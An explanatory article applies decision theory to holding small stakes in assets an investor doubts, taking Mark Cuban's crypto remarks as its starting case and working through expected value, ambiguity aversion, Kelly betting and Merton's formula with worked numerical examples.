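# Holding a small position in an asset one doubts: when it is justified and how large it should be

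## What it means to hold an asset one doubts

Some investors keep a small part of their money in an asset they think is overpriced or will probably fail, in case they are mistaken. On 3 December 2026, the American billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X that crypto had disappointed him, but that he still owned "millions of dollars worth of crypto", a fraction of his earlier holding, "just in case I'm wrong". Whether that is a good reason is a question for decision theory, and the answer depends largely on what exactly the investor doubts.

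### Cuban's statement

Cuban was writing during a sell-off. US security agencies had urged upgrades to the encryption that protects cryptocurrencies and many other services, and investors worried that AI would make older encryption easier to break. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026), Bitcoin fell almost 14%, to its lowest price since August 2024, and then recovered to about $52,800. Elon Musk had told Bitcoin holders that their coins were "safe for now". Shubnell (2026) reported in *Mark Cuban says 'BTC and most of crypto have lost their way'* that Cuban's posts were a reply to Musk.

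Cuban's complaint in the reply was about smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency. He had expected them to produce a wave of new consumer applications, as Apple's App Store did for the iPhone. "I was wrong. It never happened," he wrote. Instead he saw decentralised finance (lending and trading through such programs), token launches and speculation. The reply had little to do with encryption. He wrote that he was not claiming there was an "existential threat for crypto" or that anyone was about to hack Bitcoin, according to *Mark Cuban Admits "I Was Wrong. It Never Happened"* (Tiarsmith, 2026). He acknowledged that putting ordinary assets such as securities on a blockchain could make money by cutting costs, according to EconoTimes' *Mark Cuban Still Holds Millions in Crypto as He Criticizes Bitcoin*, but he did not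 count this as a major breakthrough.

In the same set of posts, Cuban wrote "I was wrong" about an old hope that had already failed and "just in case I'm wrong" about his present pessimism, which may or may not prove correct.

Mark Cuban has changed his mind about Bitcoin and gold before. Fortune (2022) reported him saying, in a year when Bitcoin had lost more than 60%, that he wanted it to go down "a lot further so I can buy some more". He also mocked people who owned gold in the same conversation. By May 2026 he had sold most of his Bitcoin. One reason he gave was that gold had risen to $5,000 during the Iran war while Bitcoin dropped. Bitcoin was "not the hedge that I expected it to be", he said in an interview described by Kubinec (2026) in *Billionaire Mark Cuban says bye-bye Bitcoin*. (A hedge is a holding that tends to pay when the rest of one's wealth or income does badly.) Gizmodo,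 however, thought Bitcoin had held up much better during the Iran war than in earlier crises. Anyone with this record has some reason to think their latest opinion may change too.

Cuban gave neither a probability that crypto would recover nor the percentage of his wealth he held in it. The percentage matters because a *stake* (or *position*) here means the money placed in one asset as a share of the investor's total wealth, and "millions" could be a small stake or a large one. Five million dollars is 0.5% of a fortune of one billion, but a quarter of a fortune of 20 million. Cuban did once describe a portfolio of 60% Bitcoin, 30% Ethereum (the second-largest cryptocurrency, and the main one for smart contracts) and 10% smaller tokens, but those figures add up to 100%, so they presumably describe the mix of his crypto holdings, not their share of his total wealth.

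"A fraction" is also hard to interpret. Cuban's holding shrank in value both because he sold coins and because prices fell, and only the selling reflects a decision. Bitcoin peaked at about $126,000 in October 2025, so an investor who sold nothing between then and the sell-off would have seen the holding lose about 58% of its dollar value.

It is also unclear which coins he kept. Cuban's remark was about crypto, though some headlines presented it as news about Bitcoin, and Walsh (2026) reported it under the title *Btc To Usd*. In May he had said that Ethereum disappointed him less than Bitcoin did, and he called memecoins, tokens that trade mostly on jokes and fashion, "garbage". If he kept mostly Ethereum, he is holding the part of crypto he doubts least, which makes the case less strange than it looks.

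### A ticket that costs 1 and pays 20

Cuban's case has no numbers, so a made-up example is more useful for working out the logic. In this example, a ticket costs 1 and pays either 20 or nothing.

Suppose a buyer thinks the ticket has a 10% chance of paying. If she bought a hundred such tickets, each with its own separate draw, she would spend 100. About ten of them would pay 20 each, and she would get back about 200. That makes 2 per ticket, on average, for something that cost 1. This average is the *expected value* of the ticket: the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. With *p* for the chance of success, the calculation is

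expected value = *p* × 20 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 20*p*.

A buyer who thinks the chance is 4% expects about four of every hundred tickets to pay. The hundred tickets cost him 100 and he expects to get back 80, so each is worth 0.8 to him, a fifth less than it costs.

The ticket's *break-even probability* is the chance of winning at which it neither gains nor loses on average. Setting the expected payout, 20*p*, equal to the cost of 1 gives *p* = 1/20, or 5%. For any bet that pays a fixed sum or nothing, the break-even probability is the cost divided by the payout.

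The two buyers can agree on the 5% because it depends only on the price and the payout. The 10% and the 4% are opinions, and they sound almost the same in ordinary speech. Both buyers would say that the ticket probably won't pay, yet one expects to double her money on average and the other expects to lose 20% of his. Cuban's wording is ambiguous in the same way, as are most statements of doubt about an asset, because "disappointing" could mean a probability above or below break-even.

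The expected payouts of 2 and 0.8 are averages, and no single ticket pays either amount. The 10% buyer knows that if she buys one ticket, she will most likely lose her 1. Her estimate is favourable only because the win is so large compared with the price.

The break-even probability changes with the price. At a price of 0.5, the ticket breaks even at a 2.5% chance, so it is now a good bet for the man who put the chance at 4%, even though his opinion hasn't changed. At 2.5, it breaks even at 12.5%, so the woman who put the chance at 10% should turn it down. Suppose, for simplicity, that Bitcoin will be worth $1 million per coin if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. At about $75,000, its price around Cuban's May interview, a buyer needed a 7.5% chance of success to break even. At $52,800, the buyer needs about 5.3%. But a fall in price can itself be evidence that success has become less likely,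 in which case the buyer should lower their estimate too. A lower price makes a doubtful asset a better bet only if that estimate has fallen by a smaller percentage than the price.

This example leaves out a few complications of real assets.

One is time. If the ticket paid out only after five years, the buyer would have to compare it with a safe asset over the same period. At 4% a year, 1 grows to about 1.22 in five years, so the ticket would need roughly a 6.1% chance of winning to match it. The relevant measure for an investment is therefore its *expected excess return*, the average return an investor expects from it above that of a safe asset. The ticket in this example pays at once, so its break-even chance is still 5%.

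Real assets have more than two possible outcomes, but their expected value is calculated the same way. Suppose an asset costs 1 and has a 50% chance of becoming worthless, a 40% chance of falling to half its price and a 10% chance of rising tenfold. Its expected value is 0 + 0.2 + 1, or 1.2. This is more than the asset costs, even though the investor has a 90% chance of losing money.

Finally, Cuban was keeping a holding rather than buying one, but the difference is small for this purpose. An investor who could sell at today's price but doesn't is choosing to have that money in the asset, just as a new buyer is. What he paid years ago doesn't affect what the asset will do next, though it can affect his tax bill if he sells. Taxes and fees can be a reason to keep an asset one wouldn't buy today, but Cuban didn't give that reason.

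### Three meanings of "I don't believe in it"

People who say that they don't believe in an asset may mean quite different things, and the ticket helps to pull them apart.

People who say they doubt an asset may mean that it will probably fail, with a chance of success below one half. They may instead mean that it is overpriced, so that its expected return is too low for what it costs. The first is doubt about success and the second is doubt about price. If they mean that the asset is worthless or objectionable at any price, their view is better called rejection.

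The buyer who puts the chance at 10% doubts only that the ticket will succeed. She thinks it will fail nine times in ten, but she also thinks it is cheap. The buyer who puts the chance at 4% also doubts the price, because he thinks a payout of 20 is too small to make up for how often the ticket fails. A few more estimates show where the boundaries between these kinds of doubt lie.

| Estimated chance of success | Expected value of the ticket | Average result after paying 1 | Kind of doubt |
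|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | gain of 11 | none |
| 10% | 2 | gain of 1 | success only |
| 4% | 0.8 | loss of 0.2 | success and price |
| 0% | 0 | loss of 1 | rejection as worthless |

At a price of 1, everybody who doubts the price also doubts success, since a chance below 5% is also below one half. But if the seller raised the price to 15, the break-even probability would be 75%, and a buyer who put the chance at 60% would think that the ticket will probably pay but costs too much. Many people talk about AI shares this way, saying that they expect the technology to work but think buyers have already paid for more success than is likely.

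Rejection is harder to pin down, because people often exaggerate when they call an asset worthless. Someone who calls the ticket worthless but would admit, on reflection, a 1% chance that it pays should value it at 0.2 and would do well to buy it at 0.1. His doubt is really about the price. The ticket is truly worthless only if its chance of paying is exactly zero, and someone who believes that can't consistently buy it "just in case I'm wrong".

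An objection to the asset itself is different from doubt about its odds. An investor may accept that the ticket is worth 2 and still refuse it because she thinks the seller is cheating other buyers, or that the money will pay for something harmful. Better odds would not change her mind. Some of the criticism of crypto is of this kind. Kubinec reported that Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, said that some cryptocurrencies have merit and most are scams. An investor who believes a particular token is a scam has a reason to stay out even if its expected value is high.

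It is unclear which of these Cuban meant, and he may well have meant different things about different coins. "Garbage", his word for memecoins, sounds like rejection. His verdict on crypto as a whole, that it is "the most disappointing" of all the technologies with a chance to go mainstream, is about usefulness, which is not the same as a payoff to the holder. Bitcoin reached its record price in October 2025 even though the boom in applications he hoped for never came. Cuban did not say whether he thought crypto was too expensive at that day's prices, which would be the most useful thing to know.

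The phrase "in case I'm wrong" is ambiguous for a similar reason. The 10% buyer means "in case the unlikely thing happens". Her estimate already allows for that, so she hasn't made a mistake if the ticket pays, and it is a good bet on her own figures. The 4% buyer must mean that 4% may be the wrong number, because on his figures the ticket is a bad bet even after he counts the cases in which it pays. This doubt about his own judgement gives him a reason to buy only if he has some idea of how wrong he might be, and in which direction.

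The 4% buyer may have other reasons to hold a little that don't depend on the average payoff. The ticket might pay in the years when his other investments do badly, or he might find it very hard to watch everyone else get rich from a ticket he had turned down. These reasons would support stakes of different sizes, or none. Well-known advice often leaves out which reason applies. Examples are the Bitcoin entrepreneur Wences Casares's proposal to put 1% of a portfolio into Bitcoin and the investor Howard Marks's case for a moderate holding of AI shares. The question is which kinds of doubt are compatible with holding a little of an asset, and for what reason. It is easiest to answer for the 10% buyer, who expects to gain and has only to decide how much to risk, and hard for the 4% buyer.

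## Whether any position is justified

The 10% buyer expects the ticket to return twice its price, but she will probably lose her money. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that she should still buy a stake, however much she dislikes losing money, as long as she can make it small enough. The same argument shows that the 4% buyer should not hold even a small stake.

### Arrow's result

Economists represent a person's attitude to risk with a *utility function*, *u*, which assigns a number to each level of wealth according to how much the person values it. For a risk-averse person, *u* rises less and less steeply with wealth, because an extra 1,000 matters more to someone who has 10,000 than to someone who has a million. She picks the option with the highest expected value of *u*, called its expected utility. The slope of *u* at wealth *W*, written *u*′(*W*), is the value to her of one more unit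 of money.

Let *W* be the wealth she will have if she keeps everything in a safe asset, *x* the amount she moves into the risky one, and *r* the excess return on each unit she moves. She ends with *W* + *xr*, so her expected utility is E[*u*(*W* + *xr*)], where E stands for expected value. The effect of a slightly larger stake is the derivative of this with respect to *x*, which is E[*u*′(*W* + *xr*) *r*]. At *x* = 0 she has wealth *W* whatever the asset does, so *u*′(*W*) is a fixed number and comes out of the average:

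effect of the first small stake = *u*′(*W*) × E[*r*].

Since *u*′(*W*) is positive for anyone who prefers more money to less, the sign of the derivative depends only on E[*r*], the expected excess return. Some stake is therefore better than none if and only if E[*r*] is positive. Risk aversion makes the derivative fall as *x* grows, so if the first unit lowers expected utility, each further unit lowers it more. *Single-Period Portfolio Choice and Asset Pricing* (2020) contains a full proof that a risk-averse investor holds some of an asset with a positive expected excess return.

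The reason is that halving a small stake halves the expected gain but cuts the utility lost to risk by about three quarters. For the ticket, E[*r*] is 20*p* − 1, which is positive for the 10% buyer and negative for the 4% buyer. The table gives the results for two buyers with wealth of 100 and logarithmic utility, a common choice in economics. The "value after risk" is the sure gain or loss that the buyer would find as good as the bet.

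| Amount spent on tickets | 10% buyer: average gain | 10% buyer: value after risk | 4% buyer: average gain | 4% buyer: value after risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.098 | −0.02 | −0.021 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 | −0.20 | −0.27 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 2.1 | −1.00 | −2.2 |

(The 5 goes on tickets that all win or lose together, as units of a single asset do.)

A more timid woman who also put the chance at 10% would buy fewer tickets, but still some, because at the smallest stake risk hardly matters to either buyer and each values the bet at almost exactly its average payoff. *Investment and Risk Aversion* (Border, 2018) proves more generally that if two risk-averse investors have the same beliefs, the more risk-averse one takes a position on the same side that is no larger. Risk aversion therefore affects the size of a holding, while whether to hold any depends on the expected excess return.

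A small stake does not justify a bet that loses on average, though people often defend a doubtful holding by saying it is only 1% of their money. The small size is a reason for the 4% buyer not to worry much about the mistake, but buying is still a mistake. He loses 0.2% of his wealth on average, and about 4% if he buys a similar ticket every year for twenty years. This assumes that 4% is his final estimate, after he has allowed for the chance that his own judgement is off. If that allowance raises his estimate above 5%, he should buy a little, for the same reason as the 10% buyer.

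### What the result assumes

Arrow's argument works only if the investor has no other risky holdings, small stakes carry no fixed costs, and her utility function is smooth, so that a tiny gain and an equally tiny loss matter about equally to her. If she does have other risky holdings, it also matters whether the asset pays off when the rest of her wealth does badly.

Many people's preferences are not smooth in this way. Most would turn down a coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, showed that expected-utility theory cannot sensibly explain this. Someone who refused that bet at every level of wealth, purely because extra money matters less to richer people, would also have to refuse a coin toss that loses $1,000 or wins any sum, however large. Rabin's preferred explanation is loss aversion, in which people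 judge outcomes as changes from their current wealth and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

Loss aversion can lead the 10% buyer to refuse a stake of any size. Her average winnings per ticket are 0.1 × 19, or 1.9, and her average losses are 0.9 × 1, or 0.9. If she weighs losses more than about 2.1 times as heavily as gains, she will refuse even a tenth of a ticket, because a smaller bet reduces both in the same proportion.

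This explains a refusal better than it justifies one. Rabin considered a coin toss that loses $100 or wins $200, which a loss-averse person might well decline. A hundred such tosses together have an expected gain of $5,000 and only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money, so someone who declines each toss as it comes turns down a set of bets that nearly everybody would want. The 10% buyer is in a similar position if she is offered many unrelated tickets over her life. With a hundred, she has only about a 2.4% chance of losing money overall. The argument is weaker for an investor who sees only a few such chances, or whose speculative assets all crash together.

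### When the investor doesn't know the odds

Arrow's result also assumes that the investor has a single estimate of the chance of success. People who say they hold something "in case I'm wrong" often don't have one. An investor might say only that the ticket's chance is between 3% and 12%, a range that includes both buyers' estimates.

Many people dislike bets of this kind. Economists call this reluctance to bet when the probabilities are unknown *ambiguity aversion*. The standard illustration comes from Daniel Ellsberg (1961). *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes a version in which an urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Offered a prize of 10 for naming the colour of a ball, people tend to bet on black rather than red. When they can bet on a pair of colours, they tend to choose red-or-yellow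 over black-or-yellow. Both times they choose the bet with known odds. But no single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that black is more likely than red and the second implies the reverse.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) turned this caution into a rule. Of all the probabilities they regard as possible, decision-makers judge each choice by the one that is worst for it, then pick the choice whose worst case is best. The main theoretical objection to always holding a little of a promising asset comes from applying this kind of caution to investment, as Dow and Werlang (1992) did in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*.

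The investor with the 3% to 12% range won't buy a ticket for 1, because in his worst case it has a 3% chance of paying 20 and is worth only 0.6. He won't bet against the ticket by selling one for 1 either, because his worst case is then a 12% chance of owing 20, or 2.4 on average. He buys only below 0.6, sells only above 2.4, and does nothing at any price between. In ordinary expected-utility theory, by contrast, a risk-averse investor stays out at exactly one price, the asset's expected value, as Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009) point out in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*.

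A smaller stake doesn't help him. Each ticket he buys loses 0.4 on average in his worst case, and a hundredth of a ticket loses a hundredth of that. The worst case changes from 3% to 12% as soon as he switches from buying to selling, so both look bad to him at any size. If someone holds an asset because he distrusts his own estimate, and he handles that distrust by preparing for the worst, he should hold none.

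The theory has some support as a description of how people behave. The survey *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) reports that Dimmock and colleagues found ambiguity-averse households less likely to own any shares and less likely to own foreign shares, but more likely to own shares in their employer, a company they presumably feel they know.

Whether investors *should* behave this way is more doubtful. The rule considers only the worst case, regardless of how plausible it is or how good the other cases are. An investor who puts the ticket's chance between 4.9% and 60% must refuse it at a price of 1, because at 4.9% it is worth only 0.98, though at 60% it is worth 12. Such caution can also make him refuse good bets indefinitely. Suppose he is offered a hundred unrelated tickets over his life, each with a true chance of 10%, and gives every one a range of 3% to 12%.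 He refuses them all and misses a total gain of 100 on average. If the true chance were 3%, his caution would have saved him 40 on average. Experience may not correct him, because each new asset differs enough from the last that he can always start again with a wide range.

Judging bets by their worst case causes a further problem when they come one after another. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes an agent who puts the chance of some event between 10% and 80%. She is offered a bet that loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and then a second bet with the payoffs swapped. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But at the worst probability in her range, each bet has an expected loss, $5 for the first and $7.50 for the second, so if she judges them separately she could refuse both and miss that profit. Similarly, the investor with the 3% to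 12% range would refuse to buy a ticket at 0.9 and then refuse to sell one at 1.1.

Elga concluded that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. In Elga (2012), *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, he conceded that this example doesn't defeat the worst-case rule, because an agent who knows both bets are coming would see that accepting the first makes the second attractive, and would take both. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also replied that his assumptions about rationality were too strong. But Elga notes another oddity in his correction: the worst-case rule can require someone to pay to avoid relevant information.

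Ellsberg's urn shows how a cautious person can prefer to refuse free information. A third of the balls are black, and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. She plans to bet on red-or-yellow, which has a known two-thirds chance of winning. Before she commits, someone offers to tell her for free whether the ball drawn is yellow. If it is, she wins. If it isn't, the chance that it is red could be anything from zero to two thirds, while the chance that it is black is at least one third, so she would switch to black. Her plan would then amount to a bet on black-or-yellow, whose worst-case chance of winning is only one third. Because she foresees this, she would rather not be told.

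Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard such behaviour as absurd, along with other results of ambiguity aversion, such as letting money already spent affect a later choice. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replied that the person in the example is making a reasonable trade. She values the information, but she values the ability to stick to her original plan more, and the information would take that ability away. In his view, no principle of rationality requires her to be embarrassed by this. That is a fair defence of her consistency, but an investor deciding whether to buy a doubtful asset has good reason to be wary of a rule under which he would sometimes avoid reading about it.

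An investor who is averse to ambiguity may still take a position. In a smoother model, he gives some weight to every probability in his range and extra weight to the bad ones. According to *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (2022), such an investor will generally trade some amount, but much less than his attitude to risk alone would suggest. This fits the behaviour of people who hold a little of what they doubt better than the worst-case rule does. Under the worst-case rule, the no-trade range depends on the investor starting with no risk. *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (2022) shows that this range can vanish when he already carries a risk he can't hedge, as most people with a job or a house do.

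The investor with the 3% to 12% range can therefore do better than assume 3%. If he finds the two ends equally plausible, his average is 7.5% and the ticket is worth 1.5 to him. The ticket stops being worth its price only if he gives the low end more than about 78% of the weight, which he sometimes should. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people avoid unknown odds in experiments because, in ordinary life, somebody else can often manipulate such odds. A buyer of a newly launched token faces this problem, since the sellers may know far more about it than he does. If they do, their willingness to sell is evidence that the chance is low, and he should lower his estimate, which he can do without a special rule for ambiguity.

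### Costs that do not shrink with the stake

Arrow's first small stake can be as small as one likes, but owning it takes a minimum amount of work. The investor has to open an account, keep records for the tax authorities and, if she holds cryptocurrency directly, store the keys safely. She may also spend time watching the price. This work is much the same for a holding of 100 as for one of 100,000.

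If an asset has an expected excess return of 5% a year and owning it costs the equivalent of 50 a year in money and time, a stake must be at least 1,000 to cover that cost, and somewhat more once the investor allows for risk. For a person with 50,000, a 1% stake is 500, which earns 25 a year on average, so she is better off without it. For a person with 5 million, a 1% stake earns 2,500 a year on average, and the 50 is trivial. Advice to put 1% in an asset may thus be sound for a rich investor but pointless for a poorer one with the same beliefs.

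A larger stake doesn't always make up for fixed costs, because the risk grows too. The buyer who has wealth of 100 and gives the ticket a 10% chance of winning can gain at most about 2.1 from it after allowing for risk, whatever she stakes. If fees and time cost her a fixed 3, she should not buy it, even though the ticket doubles her money on average.

A fund that holds the asset for an investor removes much of the trouble and usually charges a percentage fee. This fee sets no minimum stake, but it reduces the expected excess return, so a fee of 1% a year turns an expected excess return of 0.5% a year negative at any position size. Someone who already owns the asset has set up the holding, so she only needs to weigh the expense and effort of keeping it against those of selling. She may reasonably keep a stake that would be too small to be worth starting.

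## How large the position should be

If the buyer who gives the ticket a 10% chance of paying out sized her position to maximise her average wealth, she would stake everything she has and lose it all nine times in ten. Most work on bet sizing starts instead from a rule that John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published in 1956.

### The Kelly stake

Kelly considered a gambler who can repeat a favourable bet many times, each time staking the same share of whatever he then has. Call that share *f*, the chance of winning *p*, and the net gain per unit staked *b*. For the ticket, *b* is 20 − 1, or 19. A win multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + *bf*, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. After *n* bets, of which he wins *w*, his wealth has changed by a factor of

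(1 + *bf*)ʷ × (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ʷ.

Over a long series of bets, the share he wins settles close to *p*. Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, use this to show that the logarithm of his wealth grows, per bet, at a rate of

*g*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *bf*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

Raising *f* a little adds *pb*/(1 + *bf*) to this rate through the wins and takes away (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*) through the losses. Growth is fastest where the two are equal, and solving for *f* gives

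*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*.

This is the *Kelly stake*. For the 10% buyer it is 0.1 − 0.9/19, or 5.3% of her wealth. For a buyer who puts the chance at exactly 5%, it is zero. For the 4% buyer it is negative, which agrees with Arrow's result. Because the formula subtracts a positive amount from *p*, the Kelly stake is always smaller than the chance of winning, however large the prize.

The table shows what happens to the 10% buyer at different stakes if she is right about the odds.

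| Share of wealth staked on each ticket | Expected log growth per ticket | Wealth after 100 tickets if 10 pay (starting from 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 2.3 |
| 2.6% (half Kelly) | 1.7% | 5.2 |
| 5.3% (Kelly) | 2.1% | 7.9 |
| 10.5% (twice Kelly) | 1.0% | 2.7 |
| 13% | −0.1% | 0.9 |
| 20% | −4.4% | 0.01 |

At twice the Kelly stake she does only slightly better than at 1%, and her wealth swings much more. Growth falls to zero at a stake of about 12.8%. Beyond that she loses money in the long run, even though the ticket is worth twice its price, because losses compound and someone who has lost 20% needs a gain of 25% to recover. At a 20% stake, her average wealth after a hundred tickets is about 83 million times what she started with, but nearly all of that comes from a few extremely lucky runs. With a typical ten wins, she loses 99% of her money.

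Even with the Kelly stake of 5.3%, there is a 35% chance that ten tickets in a row fail, which would cost her 42% of her wealth. Partly for this reason, many people who accept the argument stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, a practice known as *fractional Kelly*. Half Kelly keeps about 80% of the growth in the ticket example. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, at even odds, Hakobyan and Lototsky calculate that halving the stake from 50% to 25% lowers growth by about 30% and raises the ratio of growth to its fluctuations by about 60%.

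The derivation assumes a long series of bets, but an investor may meet a given doubtful asset only once. If she has logarithmic utility, which she may not, she should still choose the same stake, because the formula for *g* is also the expected logarithm of wealth after a single bet.

### Samuelson's objection and Merton's share

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for years against Kelly's rule. He accepted that over enough bets a Kelly gambler almost certainly ends up ahead of someone who stakes any other fixed share. The 10% buyer who stakes 5.3% has about a 79% chance of being ahead of a buyer who stakes 1% after a hundred tickets, and about a 99% chance after a thousand. But he objected that a person may care how much she loses in the remaining cases, as well as how rare they are. If only four of the hundred tickets pay, the buyer who stakes 5.3% has lost 91% of her wealth and the buyer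 who stakes 1% has lost 24%.

How much this matters to her depends on her *relative risk aversion*, usually written γ. Doubling her wealth halves the value to her of one more unit of money if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), and cuts it to a sixteenth if γ is 4. Experiments usually put γ between 3 and 10, according to *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2019).

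For a buyer who believes the ticket has a 10% chance of paying off and whose relative risk aversion (γ) is 4, the best stake is about 1.0% of her wealth. That stake is worth as much to her as a sure gain of 0.4% of her wealth. She would rather buy nothing than take the Kelly stake, which would be as bad for her as a sure loss of 2.3%. Even over a thousand rounds, her best stake would be the same share of wealth each time, because her relative risk aversion is constant.

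Kelly's defenders, such as the finance professor William Ziemba, have replied to Samuelson at length. Laureti, Medo and Zhang (2007), in *Analysis of Kelly-optimal portfolios*, defend the rule without appealing to utility. They maximise the growth rate itself and insist that the logarithm in it is not a utility function. That is a fair account of what Kelly did, but it doesn't answer Samuelson, because somebody choosing a stake still needs a reason to care more about long-run growth than about the bad runs on the way. It seems safest to treat the Kelly stake as a ceiling, since a larger stake lowers growth and increases the swings. Most people have reason to stay well below it.

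For assets whose price moves continuously, Robert Merton worked out in 1969 how much an investor with a given γ should hold:

share of wealth = expected excess return ÷ (γ × variance),

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation of the return. As Hakobyan and Lototsky note, each γ gives a fixed multiple of the Kelly stake, so a γ of 2 means half Kelly and a γ of 4 a quarter. Take shares with an expected excess return of 6% a year and a standard deviation of 20%. The formula gives 150% of wealth for a γ of 1, which means borrowing to invest, and about 38% for a γ of 4.

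A doubtful asset usually gets a small share in this formula because its variance is large. Suppose an investor with a γ of 4 expects an excess return of 2% a year from a coin with a standard deviation of 60%. Her share is 0.02/(4 × 0.36), or 1.4%. Someone who holds 1% of the same coin, with the same γ, is acting as if she expected about 1.4% a year. (This leaves out how the coin moves with her other holdings.)

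Merton's formula works less well for long shots. For the ticket, with a γ of 1, it gives 2.8%, about half the true Kelly stake. This is because the formula treats variance as risk, and a surprisingly large gain adds to the variance just as a large loss does. Most of the ticket's variance comes from the prize.

### Running the formula backwards on a 1% recommendation

*The case for a small allocation to Bitcoin* (Casares, March 2019) gives both the odds and the size of the position, which advocates of a small holding rarely do. Casares gave Bitcoin at least a 50% chance of succeeding, in which case one coin might be worth over $1 million within seven to ten years, 250 times its price of about $4,000. He gave it a 30% chance of surviving but becoming irrelevant, and at least a 20% chance of failing and becoming worthless. He recommended that a $10 million portfolio put in at most $100,000,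 or 1%. He wrote that it would be irresponsible to risk more than one can afford to lose, and "almost as irresponsible" to hold none.

If we treat this as a single bet that pays 250 times the stake or nothing, then *b* is 249 and the Kelly stake is 0.5 − 0.5/249, or 49.8% of the portfolio. He recommends a fiftieth of that.

Including all three outcomes makes the calculation more faithful and widens the gap. *Sizing the bets in a focused portfolio* (Vukčević and Keser, 2024) extends Kelly's method to assets with any number of scenarios. If we guess that Bitcoin would lose half its value by becoming irrelevant, this method gives a stake of about 64%, because the investor no longer loses everything whenever Bitcoin falls short. Vukčević and Keser cap such results because the inputs are uncertain. In one example, they put no more than 30% of the money in any one company.

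The formula also works in the other direction. Solving it for *p* gives

*p* = (1 + *bf*)/(1 + *b*),

and with a stake of 1% this is 3.49/250, or 1.4%. An investor with logarithmic utility who believed in the 250-fold payout would hold exactly 1% if she thought Bitcoin had a 1.4% chance of success. Casares claimed a chance about 36 times higher.

Perhaps he, or his readers, didn't fully believe the inputs. The 250-fold payout is the weaker of the two. Casares argued that Bitcoin's total value tends to be about $7,000 per owner, and that three billion people might one day own it. But he also reported that 60 million owners held about $70 billion, which is less than $1,200 each. At that rate, a coin would be worth roughly $170,000 with three billion owners, about 42 times its price at the time. In December 2026, within the period he gave, Bitcoin cost about 13 times what it did when he wrote.

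Doubting the payout makes little difference to the stake, though. With a 42-fold payout the Kelly stake is still 49%, and it falls to 1% only if the payout is about twice the price. The stake depends almost entirely on the assumed 50% chance. A reader who thinks the chance is 10% but accepts the other assumptions gets a stake of 9.6%.

Greater risk aversion can explain the gap even if the investor accepts the stated odds. The table shows the best stake for investors who accept those odds and differ only in risk aversion (γ), assuming they bet once and don't adjust the position afterward.

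| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Ticket at a 10% chance | Casares's bet at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kelly) | 5.3% | 49.8% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

A risk aversion (γ) of about 4.4, well within the range that experiments find, gives an optimal stake of 1%. The stake is this small because 1% already multiplies the investor's wealth by about 3.5 if Bitcoin succeeds, and someone this risk-averse gains little from wealth beyond that. Casares reasoned similarly that losing 1% is bearable and that a win would more than double the whole portfolio.

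But this investor prefers an even chance of losing 1% of her wealth or multiplying it by 3.5 to an even chance of losing 5% or multiplying it by more than 13. Many people who call themselves cautious would take the second bet, so risk aversion is probably only part of the explanation.

The essay best fits a third explanation, that Casares wrote the rule for people who didn't share his opinion. He called his probabilities subjective and said that he had committed "my career, my capital and my reputation" to Bitcoin. That sounds like much more than 1%, which is what someone who believed his numbers might do. He also had his own reasons for the cap. He thought the biggest danger to Bitcoin was people investing money they couldn't afford to lose and then selling in a panic, so a limit for each buyer would protect the price for everyone. And he ran Xapo, which stored Bitcoin for its customers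 and stood to gain from every new holder. Readers are much more likely to agree to invest 1% of their savings than half.

Readers can therefore infer very little about the odds from the recommended 1%. It suits an investor who thinks the chance is 1.4% and has logarithmic utility, or one who thinks it is 50% and has a γ of 4.4. Still, 1% is too much for anyone who thinks the chance is below 0.4%, who should hold none. Casares also told investors not to sell as the holding grew, so it could become much more than 1% of the portfolio.

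### What a mistaken estimate costs

All these stakes depend on *p*, and the Kelly stake is quite sensitive to it. The buyer who puts *p* at 10% stakes 5.3%, and if she raised her estimate to 15% she would stake 10.5%.

Betting too much can do more harm than betting too little. Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time and a gambler can bet on heads at even odds. His Kelly stake is 10%. If he thinks the chance is 60%, he stakes 20% and his growth falls to about zero. If he thinks it is 50%, he stays out and his growth is also zero, so an error of five points costs about the same in either direction. With an error of ten points, a gambler who thinks the chance is 45% still stays out, but one who thinks it is 65% stakes 30% and loses about 1.5% of his wealth per bet, three times the rate at which the right stake would have increased it. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real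 world decisions* (2023) gives the general formula for such bets, under which betting too little costs a gambler at most the growth he would have had, while betting too much has no such limit.

With the ticket, a small overestimate does less harm than a small underestimate. If the true chance is 10%, a buyer who thinks it is 15% gets about half the best growth rate, and one who thinks it is 5% gets none because she doesn't buy. But if her estimate is above about 17%, her wealth shrinks in the long run even though the bet is good, and at 30% it shrinks by nearly 10% per ticket.

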